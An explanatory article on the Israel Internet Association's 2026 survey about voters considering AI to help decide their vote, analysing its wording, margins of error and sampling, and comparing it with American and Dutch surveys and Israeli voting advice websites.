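# The Israel Internet Association's 2026 election survey and the use of AI to decide how to vote

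## The survey and the election it preceded

On 30 August 2026, about eight weeks before Israel's general election of 27 October, the Israel Internet Association published a survey on artificial intelligence and false information in the campaign. The association, the non-profit that runs the country's internet domain, surveyed 1,005 people. A quarter said they were considering or intending to use AI "or another online service" to help decide their vote. The survey also found that 71% said they had frequently or occasionally come across false information about the election, and 48% said the same of people using AI to harm or defame someone.

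*AI Enters the Israeli Election*, published by CTech, the English-language technology site of the business daily Calcalist, gives more detail. Only about 15% of respondents said they had encountered no false election information. Besides those who had seen AI used as a means of attack more often, 25.6% had seen it rarely, which leaves roughly a quarter who had never seen it or gave no answer. More than half (56.8%) were familiar with fake or impersonating accounts, and 69% were highly or very highly concerned that political talk would feed violence online. Reports of false information differed little between political camps, at 73.3% of respondents on the right, 69.5% in the center and 68.9% on the left.

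The 25% figure may be older than the survey's other results. *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*, from the Jewish news agency JNS, and The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows* both treat it as part of the same survey. But CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* reports the same 25% from *Israel Digital Trends 2026*, the association's yearly study of internet habits, which is based on interviews from May. It gives figures of 39.6% for Arab respondents and 22.2% for Jewish ones. The association may have asked again in the summer and got the same result. Or it may have reissued the May figure, in which case respondents described their plans some five months before the vote, when the parties had not yet submitted their final lists of candidates.

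### The association and the polling firm

The Israel Internet Association, founded in 1994, is the Israeli branch of the Internet Society, an international non-profit. According to ICANNWiki's *Internet Society Israel Chapter*, it manages the .il domain and its Hebrew-script equivalent. It also founded and runs the Israeli Internet Exchange, where the country's internet providers pass traffic to one another. According to *Introduction to Disinformation and Fake News*, a set of Hebrew training slides by Idan Ring and Nitzan Yasur, its public work includes a helpline, safety guides, digital literacy courses, programs for Arab, ultra-Orthodox and older Israelis, and research on the Hebrew-language internet.

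The association does not promote a candidate or sell a chatbot, but it works against the harms that the survey asked about, and it released the results together with a guide for voters. This probably explains why the release emphasized danger so much, though it is no reason to doubt the percentages.

The Geocartography Group, an Israeli polling firm, carried out the survey for the association. According to JNS, the 1,005 respondents were internet users aged 18 and over, the sample represented both Jewish and Arab Israelis, and the margin of error was about three percentage points. Geocartography also did the fieldwork for the May study.

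### The election of 27 October 2026

Israelis elect the Knesset, their 120-seat parliament, by voting for ranked lists of candidates put forward by parties or alliances. The whole country is one constituency. Each voter picks one list and cannot choose among the candidates on it. Lists that win at least 3.25% of the valid votes share the seats in proportion to their votes, and each list's candidates enter the Knesset in ranked order. Since 3.25% of 120 is 3.9, a list that clears the threshold normally gets about four seats or more, while a list just below it gets none.

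No party has ever won the 61 seats needed for a majority on its own. Governments are coalitions, so an Israeli who votes for a list also indirectly votes for a bloc of lists that might govern together.

Thirty-eight lists ran in 2026. Five of them come up repeatedly in the evidence on chatbots and on the campaign:

- **Likud** is the right-wing party of Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, and led the outgoing coalition.
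- **Yashar** (Hebrew for "straight" or "honest") is the centrist party of Gadi Eisenkot, a former head of the army.
- **Beyachad** ("together", which some outlets spell B'Yachad) ran under Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister from the right.
- **The Democrats** are a left-wing party under Yair Golan, a former general.
- **Yisrael Beytenu** is the secular nationalist party of Avigdor Liberman.

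The last four made up the opposition bloc that wanted to replace Netanyahu. A voter who shared that aim still had to pick one of them, and their programs helped less than one might expect. A July comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, *Israel's general election will be like no other before* (2026), argued that the main opposition parties promised "broadly similar objectives but with greater competence" in many areas. It found that they differed from the government more in style than in direction on Iran, Lebanon and Syria.

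The Israel Democracy Institute, a research body in Jerusalem, reported in its *Special Review of Public Opinion Ahead of 2026 Elections* that only 26% of respondents thought some party properly represented their views, the lowest share since 2003. Another 35% said a party partly did, and 34% said none did. Voters who don't feel properly represented have a use for something that compares parties quickly, which makes the 25% figure less surprising than it seemed in the headlines.

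The 3.25% electoral threshold complicates the choice further. Two small right-wing lists, Ofer Winter's People of Israel and Yoaz Hendel's Reservists-Economic party, polled near the threshold and then fell short, so votes for them elected nobody. Someone considering either list needed to know its latest poll numbers as well as its policies.

After the full count, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* reported 53 seats for Netanyahu's bloc, 48 for the opposition bloc and a record 19 for the two Arab-led lists, so neither bloc had a majority without their support. Likud came first with 27 seats, although most television polls before the vote had put Yashar ahead. Yashar won 21, Beyachad 12, the Democrats eight and Yisrael Beytenu seven. An AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Netanyahu's Likud party finishes ahead in Israel vote* (2026), predicted difficult coalition talks and possibly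 another election.

### Chatbots and how widely Israelis use them

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The developers then train the models further to be helpful, follow instructions and decline some requests. A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from the continuations that its training makes probable.

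This process explains most of what can go wrong when a voter asks for help. Each pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. The wording also matters, because everything the user has typed affects which continuations are likely. For example, Pavel Israelsky, a founder of the Israeli startup Chatoptic, said in The Times of Israel's *AI chatbots are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear* that models like ChatGPT or Gemini would refuse a direct question about whom to vote for, but would name parties if the user asked which ones put the cost of living first.

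Answers can also be out of date, because a model by itself has no information about anything after its training text ends. Neither Yashar nor Beyachad, two of the largest lists of 2026, ran in the previous election, in 2022, so a model trained mostly on older material would have little or nothing on them. Many chatbots now search the web and use what they find in their replies. This makes answers more current, but their quality then depends on the quality of the pages found.

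An AI system can produce a fluent quotation from a party leader whether or not the leader ever said it, which makes invented quotations harder to spot. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israel Internet Association told voters that AI systems can confuse fact with interpretation, leave out important context, and make up facts, quotations and sources that sound credible.

Almost every Israeli who goes online has now tried an AI chatbot. In the association's May study, 88% used ChatGPT, compared with 82% for Instagram. Use was 82% among people aged 55 and over and 90% among those aged 18 to 34. Google's Gemini rose from 49% to 73% in a year, while Microsoft's Copilot stayed at 28%.

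Daily use, however, fell. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported from the previous year's edition that 85% used ChatGPT and 46% used it every day. By May 2026 the daily figure was 35%. This is a fall of 11 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the daily users, not 11% as CTech reports. Some of them may have moved to Gemini. The 88% counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, even occasionally, so it is a poor guide to how many would trust it with a political question.

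A few weeks after the election, Tamar Trabelsi-Hadad (2026) reported figures on trust in AI in *78% ask about health, only 25% write code*, an article for the Hebrew news site ynet. The figures came from a study by the association, Shenkar college, Wikimedia Israel and the Samuel Neaman Institute. In it, 53% knew that AI can give false information, but only about 38% checked its answers against other sources. Younger people used AI much more than older people did and were more aware of its limits.

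The telecommunications company Bezeq published its yearly internet report at the end of November. According to Galit Hatan (2026), in *The technological "takeover" is complete*, the report found that 96% of Israelis use AI tools, but only about 15% trust them fully. Yet one in three accept an AI's recommendation even when they doubt that it is right, according to Israel Wullman (2026), in *Not just a work tool*. Wullman also reported that 13% said they had changed their vote because of AI-made content. This figure isn't comparable with the 25% who thought about asking a chatbot, because "AI-made content" can be a campaign video in someone's feed as well as an answer that the person asked for. People are also often unsure afterwards what changed their minds.

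### How the press reported the 25%

The Hebrew press reported the survey on the morning of 30 August, in headlines that used different verbs. Walla's *One in four Israelis is considering using AI to decide whom to vote for* (2026) matched what respondents had said. Wullman's ynet article, *A quarter of Israelis will ask AI whom to vote for* (2026), made a firmer claim in its headline but used the word "considering" in its first sentence. The site's English edition, Ynetnews, used "may" in *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election*, as did JNS and CTech.

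In a second, less noticed change, Ynet wrote only of AI tools in both languages, though respondents had answered about AI "or another online service". CTech and JNS both kept that phrase. It could cover many services, including voting advice applications, which are websites that match a user's answers on policy questions to party positions by a fixed, published rule. Some of the 25% may have had one of those in mind rather than a chatbot.

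The figure had appeared in British news coverage by election day. In *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, a piece for Channel 4 News, Siobhan Kennedy (2026) called it an "alarming statistic" and said that a quarter of Israelis were "considering or intending" to use AI chatbots to decide their vote. Kennedy kept both verbs from the survey but left out the other online services that its figure included. Most of the piece is about AI-made propaganda rather than voters seeking advice. It describes images and videos that politicians were posting, including deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they did not.

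Kennedy does not say who was calling it the world's first AI election, and the label is hard to defend because voters in many countries, including the United States in 2024, had already voted with chatbots available. An opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*, made a narrower claim about Israel alone. That claim holds up much better, because Israel had last voted on 1 November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

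## How the survey was done and what its figures can bear

Details of the August survey come from press reports of the association's announcement, none of which reproduces the questionnaire. Of the four main English reports, only JNS mentions that all 1,005 respondents were internet users, and only JNS gives a margin of error, about three points at 95% confidence. The Jerusalem Post, CTech and Ynetnews describe the sample simply as representative of Israelis.

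None of the four reports gives the dates of the interviews, the languages used, or how Geocartography weighted the answers. They also omit whether the firm reached people by telephone or through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The Israel Democracy Institute gave more detail about its own poll, the *Israeli Voice Index, August 2026*, which began the day after the announcement. It interviewed 605 people in Hebrew and 150 in Arabic between 31 August and 3 September, and drew its sample from all adults rather than internet users.

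### The published results

The press reports contain the following figures. The margins of error in the last column follow from the sample size.

| What respondents said | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Considering or intending to use AI or another online service to help make an election decision | 25% | ±2.7 points |
| Met false election information frequently or occasionally | 71% | ±2.8 points |
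| Never met false election information | about 15% | ±2.2 points |
| Met fake or impersonating accounts frequently or occasionally | 56.8% | ±3.1 points |
| Never met such accounts | about 20% | ±2.5 points |
| Met AI used to harm or defame another person, frequently or occasionally | 48.2% | ±3.1 points |
| Met such use of AI rarely | 25.6% | ±2.7 points |
| Highly or very highly concerned that political talk would increase online violence | 69% | ±2.9 points |
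| Met false election information frequently or occasionally, by camp (right, center, left) | 73.3%, 69.5%, 68.9% | Unknown, as the reports give no group sizes |

The answers to the exposure questions probably ran from "frequently" through "occasionally" and "rarely" to "never". The 71% combines the top two answers, and the reports don't give the split. Someone who noticed two dubious posts all summer may therefore count the same as someone who sees ten a day. About another 14% had encountered false information only rarely or gave no answer. For fake accounts, that share was about 23%.

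The 69% figure measures worry about what the campaign might lead to, not how much online violence respondents had seen.

### What the 25% adds together

The Jerusalem Post, which gives the fullest version of the wording, reports that a quarter of respondents were "positively considering" or intended to use AI tools or another online service "to help make a decision ahead of the elections".

"Positively considering" translates a Hebrew phrase for leaning towards doing something. Most of the English reports shortened it to "considering", which also covers people who had thought about it but might well decide against it. This shortening made the finding sound weaker than it was. But the figure combines people who were leaning towards using such a service with people who had decided to, and the reports don't give the size of each group. A total of 25%, for example, could be 5% who intended to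 use one and 20% who were leaning towards it, or the reverse, and the first split would probably lead to much less actual use.

The phrase "a decision ahead of the elections" is also broader than most headlines suggested. It would naturally include choosing a party list, but someone deciding whether to vote at all could have said yes too.

The figure also doesn't show what people wanted from the service. Shaked Davran Zivan, the association's coordinator for digital literacy and online safety, discussed the finding ten days after its release in an opinion article for ynet, *Voting in an election is not looking up a recipe* (2026). She expected Israelis to ask chatbots which party best fitted their views, which candidates had really advanced an issue they cared about, and perhaps eventually whom to vote for. Only the last of these is a direct request for a voting recommendation, and the answer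 to the second consists of facts that a voter can check. The 25% would also include anyone who planned to do exactly what the association advises, which is to use a chatbot to compare party positions and then decide alone.

Davran Zivan wrote that a quarter of the public was positively considering or intending to use chatbots, and did not mention other online services. So the association, as well as journalists, gave the figure this narrower reading.

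The article credits the 25% to "a new survey", which suggests that the association asked the question in August rather than in its May study, which contained the same number. The Jerusalem Post called the figure "another Israeli Internet Association survey finding", which could mean a second finding from the same survey or a finding from a different one, so the date remains uncertain.

### Voting advice applications in Israel

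People who had "another online service" in mind could have meant one of the voting advice applications that several Israeli news sites ran during the campaign, or one of those built by private individuals.

mako's *Election Compass 2026* is a typical example. The news site mako built it with Tachlith, an Israeli policy institute whose researchers collected positions from the parties' own representatives. Each answer earns every party a number of points according to how close it comes to that party's position. The website combines the points and shows the user the three best matches. First-time voters can take a shorter version. The compass leaves out parties that polled below 1%.

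*Election Compass 2026*, published by Srugim, a news site with a mainly religious Zionist readership, has 13 questions and covers 16 parties. Its editors took the parties' positions from official platforms, Knesset votes and leaders' statements, as of September. They warn that some positions, especially those of new parties, are estimates. If a party has no public position on a question, the question doesn't count against it. Users can pick up to two topics that matter most to them, and questions on those topics count double.

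That last option can change the result. In a simplified case, a user agrees with party A on eight of the 13 questions and with party B on nine, so B leads by 69% to 62%. The user then picks conscription and religion as the most important topics. Four of the questions concern those topics, and the user agrees with A on all four but with B on only one. With those four counted twice, A has 12 points out of 17 and B has ten, so A leads by 71% to 59%. The user can see exactly why the order changed, and anyone else who gives the same answers gets the same result. A chatbot that ranks parties follows no published formula, so the user can't see exactly why it chose that order, and its answer can vary from one attempt to the next.

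The results of a fixed formula still depend on what its builders put in. A party that promises one thing and votes for another could score differently on mako, which relied on what parties said about themselves, than on Srugim, which also used their voting records. The list of parties can also go out of date. At one stage mako's compass included a joint list of Yoaz Hendel's Reservists and Hili Tropper's Zionist Home, but Hendel ran with the Economic party. Both websites covered fewer than half of the 38 lists that ran.

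Other voting advice applications use AI. Walla's *Election Quiz 2026* gives each party one to ten points for each of the user's answers, based on party positions that the site assessed with AI tools and its editors then checked. Someone planning to take this quiz could reasonably have told a pollster that they would use AI, or that they would use another online service.

Two school-leavers who were about to vote for the first time created HaKalpi ("the ballot box"). Sharon Kidon (2026) reported for ynet, in *People our age don't know what the parties offer*, that they built the site with AI tools because most of their friends voted as their parents did. Users choose the subjects that matter most to them and then see, as a percentage, how well each party matches their answers. The site had 10,000 visits in its first month.

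The daily newspaper Maariv offered its own quiz just before election day. A French immigrant built another for olim (Jewish immigrants to Israel), according to The Jerusalem Post's *New web quiz helps olim figure out who to vote for*. This quiz is available in six languages, including English, French and Hebrew.

The published figures don't show how many of the 25% were thinking of websites like these. Most probably meant chatbots, since the reported wording mentions AI first and 88% of Israelis online use ChatGPT. But these quizzes were free, took a few minutes and appeared on some of the country's most popular news sites, so it would be surprising if no respondents meant them.

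### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error shows how far a percentage from a random sample is likely to lie from the one that a pollster would get by questioning everybody. It depends on the percentage itself and on the number of people in the sample. For 25% of 1,005 people, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1005}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The true share of internet users who would have given this answer therefore probably lay between 22.3% and 27.7%. "A quarter" is a fair summary. (If the figure comes from the May study, the calculation needs that study's sample size instead.)

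JNS reports a margin of error of three percentage points, which applies to results near 50%, where sampling error is largest. In the survey, 48.2% had frequently or occasionally encountered AI used to harm or defame someone. The margin puts their share of internet users between about 45% and 51%, so the survey can't establish whether they were a minority or a narrow majority.

Differences between groups are much less certain, because each group is only part of the sample and chance affects both. Respondents on the right reported meeting false information 4.4 points more often than those on the left. The press reports don't give the size of either group, but suppose that 450 respondents identified with the right and 150 with the left. The margin for the difference is then

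$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{450} + \frac{0.689 \times 0.311}{150}} \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5 points, nearly twice the gap. With these numbers, the real difference could be anything from 13 points more on the right to four points more on the left.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed sizes of the camps. The margin of error would be smallest, at 5.6 points, if there were no center and the 1,005 respondents divided almost equally between right and left. A 4.4-point gap would therefore not be statistically significant however the sample was divided. The association was right to present exposure as something that cut across the camps, and the figures don't show that the right saw more false information or complained of it more.

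The gap between Arab and Jewish respondents in the May study, 39.6% against 22.2%, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Arabs must have made up about 16% of the sample for the two figures to average 25%. If the study had about as many respondents as the August survey, it included roughly 160 Arabs and 845 Jews, and the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about eight points. The gap was more than 17 points, though the study gives no reason for it.

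All these calculations assume the pollster picked people at random. Weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily to correct the mix of respondents, usually makes the real margins somewhat wider. If Geocartography used an online panel, its respondents had volunteered to take surveys, and no formula shows how much such people differ from everyone else.

### Who is missing from a sample of internet users

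A larger sample would narrow the margin of error, but it would still exclude people who are not online, who are the least likely to ask a chatbot about the election. Suppose that one adult in ten does not use the internet and that none of them would consult an online service about the election. The 25% of internet users would then be 22.5% of all adults. This correction is about as large as the margin of error, but it can only lower the figure. It also does not account for respondents who would not vote.

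Older people are one group that online surveys tend to miss. In a survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, reported by Israel National News in *Mass media*, television was the main news source for 74% of people aged 65 and over, but only 33% of those aged 20 to 44. People who follow a campaign on television have fewer chances to come across fake accounts, so missing some of them probably raises the exposure figures as well.

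Ultra-Orthodox Jews are another such group, because some of them avoid the open internet for religious reasons. Israeli pollsters deal with this in different ways. *Campaign Effectiveness* (2025), a report to the Government Advertising Agency on a campaign against foreign influence online, surveyed 511 adults from the polling firm Ipsos's online panel. It described the sample as representative of the relevant population, excluding the ultra-Orthodox.

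The Israel Democracy Institute took more care in May 2026 when it polled people aged 18 to 22 for its *Survey of Young People on First-Time Voting*. It surveyed 422 Jews online and weighted their answers by religious group, so that the ultra-Orthodox made up 19.5% of the weighted Jewish sample. It also surveyed 154 Arabs, some online and some by telephone.

The press reports don't say which of these approaches Geocartography's method more closely resembled. The ultra-Orthodox have two large parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, and both answer to councils of rabbis, according to mako's compass. Voters who follow rabbinic guidance probably have little interest in a chatbot's opinion. If the survey included too few of them, the 25% would be somewhat too high for the electorate as a whole.

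### What people can say about false information they have seen

The 71%, 56.8% and 48.2% figures record what people say they have seen, which may differ from what they were shown. The 71% may leave out the people most misled by a false story, since they will not report it as false, and it may well include people who wrongly distrusted a true one.

Research on Americans suggests how large such errors can be. For *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow surveyed about 1,200 adults shortly after the 2016 presidential election. They showed respondents false headlines that had circulated during the campaign, mixed with false headlines made up for the survey. About 15% said they recalled seeing the headlines that had circulated, and about 14% said the same of the made-up ones, so most of what people said they remembered may have been guesswork.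 The Israeli respondents had a harder task, since they had to think back over a whole campaign and, as far as the press reports show, were given no examples.

People are also poor judges of their own skill. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (2021), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues tested more than 8,000 Americans on real and false headlines, and about three in four overestimated how well they did compared with others. The most overconfident were worse at telling real headlines from false ones and more willing to share false stories.

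People can still recognize false news to some extent. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay (2025) combined the results of 67 experimental papers, with nearly 200,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognizing false stories as false than true stories as true. A tendency to doubt true news would push the 71% up, because people would count some accurate reports as false.

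Israelis may be especially inclined to answer a question about "fake news" with the evening news in mind. In the Central Bureau of Statistics survey, only 25% thought the media portrayed the country's situation as it really was, and 50% thought the media made it look worse.

A survey can reduce the problem by testing people on items the researchers know to be true or false. The Israel Democracy Institute included such a test in *Public Confidence in the Media and Social Networks in Israel*, a survey it ran before the second election of 2019. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the Israel Internet Association did so in 2026.

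The 71% is also hard to interpret without an earlier figure for comparison. Israelis reported a lot of false content well before this campaign. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli online users face high rates of fake content exposure*, a large share of respondents in a survey for Wikimedia Israel said they were highly exposed to it, especially teenagers. Ring and Yasur's training slides show that the association had also surveyed exposure to disinformation earlier, with the Technion, a university in Haifa. The coverage of the August survey didn't compare it with either earlier survey, so it can't show whether the election brought more false information than usual.

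The 71% figure is good evidence that most Israelis online felt surrounded by false information about the election. Determining how much there was and who spread it would require monitoring the posts themselves.

### AI used to harm or defame someone

The 48.2% figure has the same limits, and the question behind it, unlike the one about false information, may not have been about the elections. In The Jerusalem Post's wording, respondents said they encountered AI "being used to harm or defame another person". That could include a deepfake of a party leader, but also a fake nude picture of a classmate or a cloned voice used in a fraud.

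Private abuse of this sort was common in Israel before AI tools made it easier. The Israel Internet Association's *ISOC-IL Survey* found that one in five Israelis suffered stalking or harassment on social networks during 2022. One in ten said that someone had spread intimate or embarrassing pictures of them without permission. Of the respondents who had come across online violence, 82% named Facebook as the most violent network, far more than named WhatsApp or Instagram.

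A respondent also has to recognize that AI was involved. People miss convincing fakes and sometimes suspect AI in ordinary edited pictures, so the 48.2% could be too low or too high even as a count of private and political cases together. The 56.8% for fake or impersonating accounts is similarly uncertain. The reports don't tie that question to the campaign either, so the figure may include swindlers posing as banks as well as political operatives.

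## Other surveys of voters who consult chatbots

Several pollsters outside Israel have asked questions similar to the association's, though none seems to have used the same wording. Their results range from about 3% to 37%, mostly because some asked whether people were comfortable with the idea of consulting AI about their vote, while others asked whether they planned to do it or were already doing it. The Israeli figure of 25% is near the top of the range.

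### The closest American question

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Caroline Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 10% had used AI or planned to use it "to decide who to vote for".

That is 15 points below the Israeli figure, a gap too large to be due to chance. The poll's overall margin of error is 2.9 points, but it is about 1.7 for a result near 10%, so the margin for the difference between the two surveys is only about three points.

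The surveys differ, though, mostly in ways that would make the Israeli figure higher. The Israeli survey counted people who were leaning towards asking an AI but hadn't decided to, while Americans in that position had no reason to say yes. The Israeli question also included "another online service", whereas the American one covered only AI, and the American sample included adults who are not online. However, the American question also counted people who had already used AI for this purpose, which made it broader in that respect.

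The same poll found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to find out how to register. So about twice as many Americans wanted information as wanted help deciding their vote.

The Israeli wording, help with "a decision ahead of the elections", covers both getting information and choosing a list. If most respondents had information in mind, the Israeli figure should be compared with the 21% and is only four points higher, but if they took the wording to mean choosing a list, it should be compared with the 10%.

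In an earlier American poll, a smaller share of voters expected to use chatbots for information. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters between 5 and 10 May, and the newsletter CaucusAI (2026) reported the results in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Only 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. The sample was not random because the firm recruited people through targeted advertisements and text messages, and May was early to ask about plans for the November election.

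This poll is useful mainly because it also covered other sources. Far more people expected to use news articles (68%), conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%), Google Search (62%), candidates' websites (57%) and social media (53%) than AI. The press reports of the Israeli survey don't include a similar list, so it is hard to tell whether the 25% saw AI as their main guide or as one more source to try.

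Undecided voters were also less interested in chatbots than others. Of those who didn't yet know which party they would support for Congress, 9% expected to use one, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. CaucusAI reports that undecided respondents were less likely to use any of the sources. If Israelis are similar, many of the 25% already had a party in mind and wanted to check their choice, so chatbots' answers would change fewer votes than that figure suggests.

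### What Americans were doing in October

Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026. It asked whether they were using chatbots for information related to the elections, rather than whether they planned to. Ted Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% said they were, although about half of American adults use chatbots for something.

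A local news site in New York State gives a fuller breakdown in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the people who made up the 8%:

- 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues
- 71% were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere
- 65% wanted information about candidates' lives and careers
- 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for
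- 40% wanted practical information, such as how to register or where to vote

People could give more than one purpose. To get a share of all adults, each percentage has to be multiplied by the 8%. For suggestions about how to choose, that gives

$$0.08 \times 0.40 = 0.032$$

or about 3% of American adults. The 40% comes from only 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the result could be anything from about 2.7% to 3.7%. The same calculation gives about 6% for candidates' positions.

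Even the 3% may overstate how many people asked for a voting recommendation, meaning an answer that names or ranks parties or candidates for a particular voter. "Suggestions about how to choose" could also cover requests for a list of questions to think about or a good voter guide. Raphael Kahan (2026) missed this distinction in *A moment before the ballot box*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet two days before the election, when he wrote that 40% of the Americans in Pew's group were asking for actual voting recommendations.

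In practice, people move between asking for information and asking for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. When Claude declined, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and ended up with advice to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, asked Claude only for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links, and filled in the ballot on the spot. Both could have told Pew that they wanted candidates' positions, but Taylor would probably also have said she wanted suggestions, while Powers might not have.

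Pew's interviews ended more than two weeks before election day, so they miss anyone who first consulted a chatbot after that. Pew recruits its panel at random, which is better than taking volunteers. But its cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later left it, was only 3%.

Timing may explain part of the difference between Pew's 6% for candidates' positions and the 21% in the AP-NORC poll. Some of the people who told AP-NORC in September that they planned to use AI had presumably not done so by mid-October, and some never would. "AI" is also a broader term than "chatbots". Someone who reads the AI summary above Google results has used AI to learn about a candidate, but may not think of that as using a chatbot.

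### The Dutch survey

The Netherlands is a better comparison for Israel than the United States is, because Dutch voters also choose among many party lists and no party governs alone. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities that studies how algorithms affect society, asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for advice on political candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election advice* (2025) reported that 10% were likely to, 13% might, and 77% were unlikely to.

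In the Dutch survey, the share is 10%, or 23% if the 13% who answered "maybe" are included. The higher figure is almost the same as the Israeli one, but the two aren't equivalent, since a Dutch "maybe" doesn't imply a lean towards asking a chatbot.

Age made a large difference:

| Age | Likely to ask | Might ask | Unlikely to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
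| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

In the American polls, too, younger people were more likely to use chatbots for election information, or to expect to. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to use one, compared with 8% of those over 65.

AlgoSoc calculated that its 10% represents about 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of eligible voters would be closer to 1.3 million. The consortium also suggested that the real share could be higher, because people tend to underreport behavior that others might disapprove of. This is plausible for the Netherlands, where 69.2% of the same respondents worried about others getting incorrect political information from AI. It is harder to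 say whether Israelis are embarrassed to use AI this way.

### How the figure falls

The highest figure, 37%, is the share of people who were comfortable with using AI to help choose a candidate, not the share who had done so or planned to. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* surveyed 1,000 American adults in March 2026 and found that 11.3% were very comfortable with it and 25.5% were somewhat comfortable. The table lists this result with the others, from highest to lowest.

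| Survey | Sample | What people said yes to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, March 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Comfortable with using AI to help choose a candidate | 37% |
| Israel Internet Association, published August 2026 | 1,005 Israeli internet users | Positively considering or intending to use AI or another online service to help make an election decision | 25% |
| AlgoSoc, October 2025 | 1,220 Dutch citizens | Likely to ask a chatbot for election advice, or might | 23% |
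| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Change Research (CaucusAI), May 2026 | 1,892 US registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AlgoSoc, October 2025 | 1,220 Dutch citizens | Likely to ask a chatbot for election advice | 10% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
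| Pew (Van Green), October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Using a chatbot for election information | 8% |
| Pew (Van Green), October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Using a chatbot for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 3% |

These surveys used different samples and methods, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little, but the general direction is clear enough. Among Americans alone, the share falls from 37% who were comfortable with AI help choosing to 10% who had used it for this or planned to and about 3% who were looking for suggestions in mid-October.

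A question's wording can also inflate the share of people who report using chatbots. Verasight asked people for their reason "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics", with "never" as a possible answer. About 56% said never, which suggests that about 44% of American adults use chatbots for politics, though according to Pew only about half use them for anything. Verasight's figure should be higher than Pew's 8% because its question covered politics in general, not one election. But the question also assumed that people use chatbots this way, which probably led some who don't to pick a reason anyway.

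### Where young Israelis get political information

In the Israel Democracy Institute's May 2026 survey of first-time voters, people aged 18 to 22 named their two main sources of information about politics. Their answers showed that chatbots played only a small part in their political lives, although Israelis of this age might be expected to use them most.

| Source | Jews | Arabs |
|---|---|---|
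| Social networks | 39% | 66% |
| News websites | 35% | 27% |
| Family and friends | 34% | 18% |
| Television | 27% | 24% |
| Telegram or WhatsApp groups | 19% | 11% |
| Newspapers | 15% | 3% |
| YouTube | 6% | 6% |
| Podcasts | 4% | 3% |
| Telephone news lines | 3% | 0% |

These figures come from the institute's chart. In its text, the institute gives 45% instead of 39% for Jews who relied on social networks, and it doesn't explain the difference. Newspapers were the most common answer among the young ultra-Orthodox.

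The published list of sources does not include chatbots. A respondent who relied on one would have had to choose "other", and no more than 2% of either group did. People tend to choose from the options listed, so this figure probably undercounts chatbot users. Even so, if a quarter of young Israelis had considered a chatbot a main source of political information in May, "other" should have been well above 2%.

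That is consistent with the association's 25%, since a person can follow politics on Instagram all year and ask ChatGPT one question the night before the election. But it suggests that most of the 25% were thinking of occasional help.

The survey also found that 64% of these young voters did not look for political content on social networks but saw what their feeds showed them. Chatbots give political information only to people who ask for it, and many who expect to ask may never do so.

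### Actual use in the Israeli election

Nobody appears to have published an Israeli survey after 27 October that asked whether people had used a chatbot to help decide their vote. British researchers asked voters a similar question after the 2024 general election. In Bezeq's survey, 13% of Israelis said AI-made content had changed their vote, but that figure is not limited to chatbots.

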